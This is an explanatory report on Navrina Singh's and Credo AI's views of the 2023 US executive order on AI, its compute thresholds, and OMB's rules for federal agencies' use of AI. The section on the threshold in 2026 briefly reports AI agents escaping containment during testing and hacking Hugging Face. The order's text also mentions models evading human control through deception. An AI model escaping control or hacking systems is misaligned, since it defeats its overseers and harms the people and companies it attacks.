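# Navrina Singh on the 2023 US Executive Order on AI and the guidance to federal agencies

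## October 2023: the executive order and Singh's first response

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, a company that sells software for governing artificial intelligence. In 2022 she joined the committee that advises the US president on AI. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to the federal government on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management rules to federal agencies, published draft rules for the agencies' own use of AI. It finalized them in March 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the rules that April.

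Singh commented on the order the day Biden signed it and returned to federal AI policy several times in the following years. The record is small. Some statements are hers alone, some she wrote with a colleague, and others came from Credo AI's staff or the company as a whole. A company post is weaker evidence of her own views than a statement under her name.

### Singh, Credo AI and the advisory committee

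Singh is an engineer by training. She spent more than ten years in research and development at Qualcomm, where she worked on wireless technology for mobile devices, according to *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association’s 2026 Luminary Award* (Kumar, 2026). Microsoft then recruited her for its software and cloud computing business, where she began to ask what responsible AI would look like. She founded Credo AI in 2020.

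Credo AI's platform lets an organisation measure and monitor the AI systems it uses and manage their risks in one place. It also helps the organisation keep up with regulations and technical standards in different countries, and with its own internal rules. Judging from *Navrina Singh*, a biography on the website of the professional association IAPP, the intended buyers are businesses already adopting AI. Singh calls this field "AI governance", by which she means an organisation's own policies, processes and tools for understanding and controlling its AI risks, as distinct from state regulation.

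The two are connected commercially, though. New government rules or standards for AI give companies more to comply with, and Credo AI sells help with complying. The company also takes part in policymaking. Credo AI's *Our Ethos* describes a policy team in touch with members of Congress, governors, mayors and state legislators. Singh therefore had a business interest in the government taking AI risk seriously, which is useful to know when weighing her praise for the order, though it doesn't make her opinion insincere.

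Her public role is a seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress called for in a 2020 law. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members, including Singh, in April 2022, and the committee first met on 4 May. Its members included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Anthropic, several universities and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. The committee can only advise. Its staff come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), members are unpaid, and the committee reports to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Members who mention their seat in a personal public statement must add that the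 views are their own.

Singh probably still serves on the committee, but there is no public list of current members to confirm it. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page updated in July 2026, offers their names only on request. Kumar, writing in August 2026, lists the seat among Singh's current roles, but the article relies on a profile of Singh as a prize-winning graduate. Terms generally last three years and a member may serve two in a row, so a first term that began in April 2022 would have ended in the spring of 2025, and a full second term would run to 2028. The committee continued after the change of president. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reports that its members approved the ten recommendations in January 2025. It does not seem very active now, as the NIST page lists no scheduled meetings.

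The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee had more influence in 2023, when the order took up several proposals from its first-year report. The committee's statement that November, *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023), welcomed this and listed, among other things, a Chief AI Officer in each agency (an official who promotes the use of AI there and manages its risks), wide adoption of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and a pilot of a shared national research resource. It "strongly" supported the order as a whole. When Singh praised the order, she was praising a document that had adopted advice from her own committee. The statement carries no individual names and does not show which of the proposals she had argued for herself.

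### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Responsible AI Institute's *Biden’s EO on AI is a Signal to Industry and Global Partners* notes that it has the force of law within that branch. Biden's earlier steps on AI had no such force. His Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a set of principles, and the safety commitments he secured from leading AI companies in July 2023 were voluntary.

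Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission. The order's commands to agencies therefore did not cover these bodies, though Biden could encourage them to act.

A president has even less direct power over private companies, and can create a new duty for them by order only if Congress has already granted that power in a statute. Biden used the Defense Production Act for the developers of the largest AI models. Presidents associate that 1950 law mostly with war, though the government had recently used it to get respirators made during the pandemic. Biden also wanted cloud computing providers to report foreign customers training powerful models on their machines, and for that he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Michigan Public (2023) reported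 that officials said they had a few other means of enforcement but stressed that actual regulation had to come from Congress. Biden (2023) made the same point in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, telling the audience, "we still need Congress to act".

The other weakness is that a later president can cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress. Gizmodo pointed out in its coverage of the signing that this order would be at risk if Biden lost the next election. Trump canceled it on his first day back in office.

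### The order in outline

Biden's unusually large order ran to nearly 20,000 words, according to Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. It gave instructions to over twenty agencies, with deadlines of between 30 and 365 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*.

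The order's stated purpose was to get the benefits of AI while containing its harms, which Biden said included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, the displacement of workers and risks to national security. It set out eight principles: making AI safe and secure, promoting innovation and competition, supporting workers, advancing civil rights, protecting consumers, guarding privacy, managing the risks of the government's own AI, and leading abroad. Most of the rest of the order required named departments to write guidelines, set up programmes or deliver reports by set deadlines.

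The main exception was the reporting duty on developers of what the order called dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), suit a wide range of uses, and could perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text gives three examples of such risks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities. In practice, a threshold for the amount of computation used in training determined who had to report.

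*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes the information the Commerce Department had to demand within 90 days. A company building such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned the model's weights (the file of learned numbers, which is all a thief would need to copy the model) and how it secured them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

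The order required companies to inform the government about their most powerful systems and to share test results. It created no licence and gave no official the power to block a model whose results looked bad. Biden overstated the requirement at the ceremony, saying that companies would have to "prove" these systems safe before the government allowed anyone to use them.

Biden's order assigned much of the technical work to NIST. In January 2023 the agency had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organisations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The order gave it 270 days to produce guidelines for safe and secure AI, along with companion material to the framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Dougall and Ostrowski report that NIST also had to write procedures for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks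 for evaluating and auditing AI systems, with particular attention to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The guidelines would still be voluntary for private companies, but they matter to a firm like Credo AI because a company that wants to show it is careful needs a standard to be measured against.

Biden also instructed OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI. These would include minimum risk-management practices, some taken from NIST's framework, wherever an agency's AI affected people's rights or safety. The rules could influence the private sector without a new law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Scientific American to expect a "trickle-down effect" because the government buys a great deal of AI, and suppliers that must meet a requirement for a federal customer will often meet it for their other customers too.

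### Singh's statement of 30 October

Credo AI attended the signing, as Fuelle and Singh (2023) told the company's readers a little over two weeks later in *Understanding the White House Executive Order*. Axios (2023) described a packed East Room with executives, legislators, cabinet members and campaigners for children's online safety.

The following day the White House (2023) published a page of favourable reactions, including two sentences from Singh. She called the order "the right move for right now", because one cannot expect policies to be perfect at the outset while legislation is still under discussion. She added that it "really shows AI is a top priority for government".

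It is unclear where she first said this. The page labels the quotation a statement of 30 October, unlike the tweets on the same page, but names no press release, interview or news outlet. The loose phrasing sounds more like an answer to a reporter than a text that a company drafted and approved. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the White House may have taken two sentences from a longer conversation.

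In her first sentence, Singh argued briefly for the order by comparing it with the alternative that autumn, which was to wait while Congress talked. On that comparison the order's faults matter less, because legislators can correct them later. The argument depends heavily on Congress eventually passing a law. If it doesn't, the stopgap is the whole policy and the next president can remove it. That is roughly what happened, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time Trump revoked the order. In her second sentence she claimed less, and the claim is hard to dispute, because a president who invokes a wartime production statute over a technology plainly regards it as important.

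Singh did not single out any provision for praise or criticism, although "perfect at the onset" implies that she saw some room for improvement. She did not mention the NIST guidelines or the rules for agencies, the parts closest to her own work, or discuss enforcement or how long the order might last. The White House page listed her under "Industry Leaders" as the founder of Credo AI. It did not mention her seat on the president's advisory committee, whose advice the order had partly adopted.

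Others on the same page were warmer or more specific. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, called the order "the gold standard" for regulating AI at that moment, for reasons that included its support for research and its focus on overseeing practical risks. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, appreciated the plans to attract skilled workers, coordinate agencies and speed up standards, but did not mention the reporting duty. Suzan DelBene, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, was probably the closest to Singh. She welcomed the order but warned that "executive action can only take us so far", and both women treated it as a step towards legislation. DelBene, however, named the missing law, a national standard for data privacy, and held Congress responsible for the delay, whereas Singh mentioned the unfinished legislation only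 as a reason to be patient with the order.

The White House compiled its page to show support, so it was unlikely to include much criticism. Some of the most useful criticism came from Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science who served on the same committee as Singh. Speaking to Scientific American in a personal capacity, he said he thought the order was a very important advance but doubted that agencies could carry it out. He had tracked earlier executive orders on AI and found that agencies had verifiably implemented less than half of the required actions. Government expertise was also limited, because fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs went to work there. Ho also saw places where officials were asking for something that engineers could not yet deliver. For example, the Commerce Department had to identify good practice for labelling AI-generated content, though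 no robust method of watermarking it existed.

Ho's worry is compatible with Singh's two sentences, since AI can be a top priority for a government that lacks the staff to act on it. But his test of the order was how much of it the agencies would finish, and Singh did not address that in her first response.

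## November 2023: the provisions Singh valued and those she doubted

Credo AI published a much longer response on 16 November 2023. Singh and Evi Fuelle, the company's global policy director, wrote it with three credited contributors for businesses that wanted to know what the order would mean for them. It is the fullest assessment of the order under Singh's name, though it doesn't distinguish her judgements from Fuelle's. They liked the order and called it a "bat-signal" to the world's AI community, but they had doubts about how it selected powerful models for scrutiny and who would write the standards.

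### Testing, benchmarks and federal contracts

Fuelle and Singh were most pleased about testing, and singled out NIST's work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which anyone can use to compare systems. An audit examines a system against a standard and is usually done by someone who did not build it. Without an agreed standard, each auditor picks their own test, and a customer can't tell what a pass means. Fuelle and Singh made a similar point about the order's plans for red-teaming, watermarking and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from). They argued that certification and auditing depend on standards of this kind.

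They read this part of the order accurately. The Federal Register text describes the benchmark initiative in almost the same words, and Biden also assigned related tasks. NIST had to extend its guide to secure software development to cover generative AI and the largest models. It also had to help provide testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. The Department of Energy had to plan its own tools for checking whether a model's output could create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or threats to infrastructure. Biden wanted those tools to work on models somewhat more capable than existing ones. All of this was due by late July 2024.

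Fuelle and Singh were slightly off in listing a new institute at the Commerce Department among the work to come under the order. Biden gave the tasks to NIST and did not mention an institute in that section of the order. His administration announced the US AI Safety Institute separately, on 1 November.

They were less convincing when they welcomed testing standards for AI "broadly". To show that the standards went beyond generative AI and dual-use foundation models, they quoted a phrase about "new and existing AI" that agencies develop, use or buy. But the phrase comes from OMB's draft rules, as their footnote shows, and covers only the government's AI. Biden did state as a principle that AI systems in general need "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", but the assignments he gave NIST mostly concern the newest and largest models. The companion guides cover generative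 AI, the red-teaming procedures are "especially" for dual-use foundation models, and the benchmarks focus on abilities that could cause harm, such as hacking. These assignments would have offered little help to a bank using an older, simpler kind of model to score loan applicants.

Fuelle and Singh expected federal contracts to be the main way the order would affect companies it did not bind. They wrote that standards for agencies, their contractors and the largest developers would "inevitably force change across the private industry at large". Gary Marchant had predicted the same trickle-down effect a few weeks earlier.

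The mechanism is plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong. Suppliers would face pressure only after OMB had finished its rules and agencies had started writing them into contracts. Fuelle and Singh reported that OMB had 150 days for the rules and another 180 to develop a way of bringing contracts into line, a schedule that ended in late September 2024, less than four months before Trump revoked the order. A supplier with no government customers could have ignored the process. Fuelle and Singh also mentioned a more modest route, in which private companies use the government's checks when buying AI products. This route requires no government contract, but it depends on the checks being useful.

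### How the compute threshold worked

Fuelle and Singh also welcomed what they called "tiering", meaning closer scrutiny for more powerful systems and less for the rest. They thought rules could leave room for innovation only by concentrating on the systems with the greatest risk. It is difficult to decide which systems those are. Biden's order did so by counting the calculations used to train a model.

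A model's training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train it. Biden told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions under which a developer had to report. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

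A rule of thumb gives a good estimate of where a language model falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads, often a word or part of one. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter in light of the error takes about four more.

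Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just under the general threshold, so the developer does not have to report it. With 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the developer must report. The lower threshold for biological models applies to far smaller systems. Trained on a trillion tokens of sequence data, a model with 15 billion parameters stays under it at 9 × 10²² operations, while one with 20 billion exceeds it at 1.2 × 10²³.

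In many recent designs, each token passes through only a fraction of the model's parameters, and only that fraction counts toward the estimate. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Biden's order refers to the computing power used to train a model and has no rule about which stages to include.

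The order set a separate threshold for hardware. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the other threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so in practice it would take longer.

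Fuelle and Singh gave both model thresholds correctly, but they loosely described the lower one as applying to AI systems "processing" biological sequence data. Under the order, which threshold applied depended on the data used to train the model, so a general chatbot that could read a DNA sequence would still have been subject to the higher threshold.

### The objections to biology and to compute

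Fuelle and Singh first objected that biology was too narrow a special case. They were "concerned" that it would not capture other systems with the potential for extreme effects on society, but they did not name any.

The objection is a fair criticism of the thresholds but not of the order as a whole. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also covered cyberattacks and escape from human control. Until NIST had written its guidance, developers had to share the results of any tests they had run on several dangers, including a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws or to copy itself. But all of this applied only to developers of models above the threshold, and biology was the only field with a lower threshold.

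There is a reasonable case for treating biology differently. A specialised biological model can be small and still be dangerous, so a threshold designed for chatbots would miss it. Officials can also check fairly easily whether most of the training data consists of biological sequences. Hacking is harder to single out, because the models that are good at it are mostly general models that are good at programming. A lower threshold for "cyber models" would have needed a definition that nobody had in 2023. If so, the way to fill the gap is to test what general models can do, and their second objection led to the same conclusion.

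The second objection was that compute is "not a sufficient proxy for risky capabilities in the long term". Fuelle and Singh accepted compute as a reasonable first step when combined with information about how people use a system. They wanted the government to quickly add direct tests of a model's abilities before deployment and evidence of its effects on society afterwards. That evidence would have shifted some attention from developers' laboratories to ordinary businesses, where a modest model that no compute threshold would identify can do a lot of harm by screening millions of job applicants.

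The order already included some direct testing, since developers had to report their red-team results. But this requirement applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer who found a way to build a dangerous model with less would not have had to report its results to the government.

Still, compute had advantages. Biden wanted to hear from companies that only intended to build such a model. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to buy. The number is also harder to dispute than whether a model is good enough at chemistry to be dangerous. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and university laboratories. In November 2023 there were also few alternatives, because NIST had only just been given the job of developing the benchmarks.

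The threshold could also be changed. Biden required the Commerce Department to update the "technical conditions" regularly and did not limit them to compute. The department could have lowered the threshold or perhaps added a test of abilities, which is close to what Fuelle and Singh were asking for. Trump revoked the order before the department had finalised any new conditions.

### The threshold in 2026

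The best evidence on the second objection came three years later from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Under Biden's original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models, even though the models of 2026 are far more capable than any available when he signed the order.

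The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Selective counting therefore does not explain why the models fell below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it. That seems likely, so the old threshold might still have covered the most powerful systems.

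The threshold might not have caught them for long. Nesov, an outsider, guessed that an early version of Fable took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods get the same result with a third of the computation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, which is right at the threshold, and one further improvement would take it below. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year, even if nobody tries to evade it.

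California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure of 10²⁶. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If McCandlish is right, the case supports both of Fuelle and Singh's objections, because the danger came from hacking, which had no separate lower threshold, and the compute threshold did not cover it.

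The same events make their remedy look less complete. They asked for tests before deployment, but in several of the 2026 incidents the models escaped while developers were still testing them, so a check just before release would have come too late. California's government has since recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

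There is also no obvious single number to replace compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of ability than a count of operations. But Kaplan noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability, so someone would still have to test them.

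Anthropic still favors a compute threshold, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the one for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish argued that regulators should also look at a model's abilities and at how fast AI is speeding up research. This combination is close to what Fuelle and Singh proposed in 2023, with compute as a first filter alongside direct evidence of ability. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

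A lower threshold has drawbacks too. In the earlier example, cutting the model to 100 billion parameters and keeping the 20 trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would now exceed the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a threshold would burden smaller developers while richer laboratories could absorb the expense. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure, two days after that article, makes the gap look much smaller for most of Anthropic's models. Sacks's point about cost still stands, and it is a good reason to prefer direct tests where they exist, since a test can clear a large model that is harmless.

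### Breadth, depth and who writes the standards

At the end of the article, Fuelle and Singh wrote that the order was "ambitious and comprehensive" but had breadth without depth in some areas. They did not say which.

Their survey of industries suggests that the order left the details for almost all companies to later documents. They told readers that most of the effects on hiring would depend on guidance the Department of Labor had a year to publish. In insurance, Biden encouraged regulators to check models for bias and to consider new rules. Banks could expect a Treasury report within 150 days on good practice in managing cybersecurity risks from AI. Biden was much more precise about the handful of large developers, specifying even the speed of the connections between machines. Most of Credo AI's potential customers were outside that group.

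The vagueness probably made the order harder to summarise. Fuelle and Singh told financial firms to expect to give cloud companies banking information about foreign customers. The section they cited would require cloud companies' foreign resellers, not banks, to verify their own customers' identities and record how they paid.

Leaving so much to later documents also gave a lot of influence to whoever helped write them. Fuelle and Singh warned of regulatory capture, in which the businesses a regulator oversees shape its rules for their own benefit. They wanted researchers in auditing, benchmarking and evaluation to take part in the agencies' work, "beyond just foundation model and LLM developers". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) They did not explain how capture would happen, but it could plausibly begin with an agency that is short of experts. Such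 an agency will tend to rely on the developers, who know their models best and employ many of the people who can test them, and the developers might favour tests that their own models already pass.

Biden had partly addressed this concern by telling agencies to consider the views of academia, civil society, labour unions and others, though only "as feasible". The Federal Register text also names "third-party evaluators" among those the Department of Energy should consult about its testing tools. NIST's instructions have no such list. They call for guidelines that promote "consensus industry standards", and if the industry consists of a few large laboratories, a consensus among them is what Fuelle and Singh were worried about. Their warning was therefore most relevant to NIST, even though they had praised its work more than any other agency's.

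It also served their interests, since firms like Credo AI would have been among the auditing and evaluation specialists given a place in the process. Fuelle and Singh ended the article by saying they looked forward to continuing to "partner" with the government on carrying out the order.

This doesn't make the advice wrong, because NIST did need people who could test a model without having built it, and there were few places to find them outside companies and universities with some stake in the result. But auditors can shape a standard to suit themselves too, since they gain from rules that require more testing or the kind of testing they sell. Fuelle and Singh proposed no safeguard against that. California has since tried to provide one with AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026. Under the law, the state will keep a register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence.

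## November 2023 to April 2025: the rules for federal agencies

NIST's guidelines were voluntary, but OMB could give the agencies binding rules. OMB released a draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 1 November 2023 and the final version, usually called M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

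### Three versions of the rules

Biden's order identified models by the computation used to train them, while OMB's rules depended on how an agency used a system, so even a very simple system could be covered. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, give the example of a score that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort patients by health risk. The score uses logistic regression, an old statistical method that needs almost no computing power.

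M-24-10 required minimum practices for two kinds of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for a decision that seriously affected a particular person's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The memorandum covered nearly every executive agency, including the independent regulators that the order had left out. It excluded AI in national security systems and exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

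| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | One in each agency within 60 days | Same | Keep or name one within 60 days |
| Inventory of AI uses | Yearly and public, with details of risks from 2024 | Same | Yearly and public, with details left to later instructions |
| Minimum practices | Eight for all covered AI, six more if rights-impacting | Nine for all covered AI, six more if rights-impacting | One set for "high-impact" AI; limited pilots exempt |
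| Waivers | Chief AI Officer grants them and tells OMB | Same, plus a yearly check and a public summary | Same as M-24-10 |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The Chief AI Officer had to promote AI, manage its risks and decide when to waive a requirement. An officer whose success depended partly on getting AI into use may have found it hard to be strict about it, although one with no interest in adoption might have blocked everything. In the largest agencies, the officer was also vice-chair of a board of senior officials, under the deputy secretary.

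### A diagnostic aid in a veterans' hospital

If a veterans' hospital had wanted to buy a system that flags chest scans likely to show lung cancer, all fifteen practices in M-24-10 would have applied, because OMB presumed that medical diagnosis affected both safety and rights. The department's Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption, but only with a written risk assessment of that system and a report to OMB within 30 days.

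The department would start with an impact assessment. It would record what the system is for and how it will measure the benefit, perhaps as fewer days between scan and diagnosis. It would also record who could be harmed if the system failed, and how it might fail when busy doctors use it. Then it would check the data, because a model that learned mostly from scans of younger civilians might do badly on elderly veterans. If the vendor refused to share its training data, the department would need a description detailed enough to judge whether the data suited the purpose.

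The next step is to test the system in conditions as close as possible to those in the hospital. For example, a system might catch 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy scans. If the vendor tests it on 1,000 scans, half of them showing cancer, it flags 450 cancers and 25 healthy scans, so about 95% of its warnings are right. But if only 10 in every 1,000 of the hospital's patients have cancer, it flags 9 of them along with about 50 healthy people. Only about 15% of its warnings are then right, and the hospital's doctors have to deal with five or six false alarms for every cancer it catches. A department without access to the model could still run this test by giving the system scans and checking its answers.

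The next step was an independent evaluation. Someone who had not helped develop the system reviewed the paperwork, including at least the impact assessment and the test results, and had to decide whether the system worked as intended and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. OMB allowed the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another office in the agency to do this, so the reviewer had to be independent of the developers but not of the agency.

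Because the system affects rights, the department must also compare its performance across demographic groups before using it. If the system misses more cancers in Black veterans than in white ones, the department must reduce the gap where it would lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the department can't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the system for decisions. It must also consult the people affected, in this case the patients and probably the staff.

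Once the system is in use, the department must keep monitoring it, because a new scanner could produce slightly different images and make the model less accurate. At least once a year, and after any significant change, people must review the risks and repeat the real-world test. If the risks become unacceptable and the department can't reduce them enough, it must stop using the system.

Doctors need training too, partly to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The department must also decide which actions the system may take only with a person's involvement. For example, the department might let the software move a suspicious scan to the front of the queue but require a radiologist to look at every scan the software marks as clear.

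Finally, the department would have to describe the system in plain language in its public inventory and tell patients when it was likely to affect them. If the AI led to a decision against a patient, such as refusing treatment, the department would have to notify that patient. It would also have to offer an appeal to a human and a way to opt out of the AI, but in both cases only "where practicable". Many of the practices had similar qualifications, which left the department plenty of room for judgement.

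### Comply or stop

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to carry out the practices or stop using the AI. The hospital in the example would have had to switch its system off until it complied. An agency could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, but had to apply before 15 October. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement if meeting it would make people less safe overall, endanger rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

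Enforcement was the weak point. Some members of the public asked OMB to make an agency's funding depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in its reply to comments on the draft, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB could ask for an agency's records, but the agency was first responsible for finding its own failures and shutting down its systems.

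The deadline came 50 days before Trump revoked the order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 also rested on two acts of Congress, and it remained in place until M-25-21 replaced it. The duty to comply or stop was therefore in force under M-24-10 for about four months, and an agency with a full one-year extension never had to meet it.

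### What the public disputed

OMB received 208 comments between 2 November and 5 December 2023. Many commenters thought the original August deadline was too early, especially because OMB had yet to write its rules on buying AI, and OMB gave agencies four more months. Others worried that Chief AI Officers could waive too much, and some wanted time limits on waivers or no waivers at all. OMB kept the waivers but added the yearly check and the public summary, which was a modest improvement because outsiders could read the reasons for waivers.

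Some commenters said that documenting everything in a very large training dataset was infeasible and could expose trade secrets, and they wanted OMB to concentrate on what a system produces. OMB replied that a sufficient description would do, but it kept the requirement because flawed training data affects how a system performs later. The hospital example supports OMB's position. A test might show that the model does badly on elderly patients, but knowing that its training data included few of them would help explain why and suggest where else it might fail.

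OMB refused to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. It also rejected a request to run the checks through the government's central security approval for cloud services. Some commenters had hoped vendors could show compliance once and then sell to every agency. OMB answered that a text-summarising tool needs a very different test for reviewing veterans' benefits applications than for condensing news articles. That is a good argument, but the decision meant more repeated work for agencies and vendors. OMB offered shared templates to reduce it.

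The reply has no entry on who should carry out the independent evaluation, and the final memorandum kept the draft's in-house reviewer. In the draft's advice on buying generative AI, OMB encouraged agencies to require "external AI red teaming" in contracts. In the final version, OMB changed this to the results of "internal or external" testing. Both were recommendations, but the change made an outside check less likely.

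An in-house reviewer knows the work, can see confidential records and costs less to bring in. But the reviewer may answer to the same leaders who want the system running, and M-24-10 let the Chief AI Officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI, do the review. For a use such as cancer diagnosis, an outside evaluator would have been worth the expense.

### The replacement of April 2025

The Trump administration presented M-25-21 as a way to speed up the use of AI. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of OMB's technology office blamed a widening gap in adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". But OMB kept much of the substance of the earlier guidance. It still required testing before use, an impact assessment and an end to any high-impact use that did not comply. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates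 on Prior Executive Order*, patient diagnosis was still on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the hospital's system would still be subject to these checks.

Friedler and Selbst found that the new rules mostly continued the old ones, with less attention to bias and equity. Friedler had contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, so she had some reason to want it to last. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly called the new rules "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place" in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*.

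OMB also loosened the rules in less obvious ways. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not actually affect rights or safety. OMB now let another suitable official decide this and notify the officer in writing. It also told agencies to let trained officials accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level", and exempted limited pilots if the Chief AI Officer approved them. A hospital could now test the cancer system on one ward with fewer checks, though it still had to apply the practices where practicable.

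Agencies must apply the minimum practices only to systems that meet the definition of high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside this category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-24-10 had presumed that screening job applicants affected their rights.

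### What Singh and Fuelle took from the draft

Fuelle and Singh covered both the order and the draft in their November 2023 article. They told businesses that each agency would have a Chief AI Officer and that the rules would apply to AI the government bought as well as AI it built. They also suggested that private buyers use the government's checks. This was practical, since a private hospital could ask a vendor for the same description of its training data and run the same test on its own patients.

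Fuelle and Singh accurately listed the eight minimum practices that applied to all covered AI but left out the six extra ones for AI that affected rights. The omitted practices included requirements to consult affected groups, tell people about decisions against them, hear their appeals and let them opt out. These were the practices that gave members of the public ways to challenge an agency. Fuelle and Singh also noted, without objecting, that the independent evaluator would be an office inside the agency.

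They overstated the effect on suppliers when they wrote that procurement standards would "mandate" responsible practices. The draft only made recommendations about contracts, and OMB confirmed in its reply that M-24-10 required no particular contract terms. Vendors would face indirect pressure, because an agency that couldn't get enough information to complete its checks would have to stop using the product.

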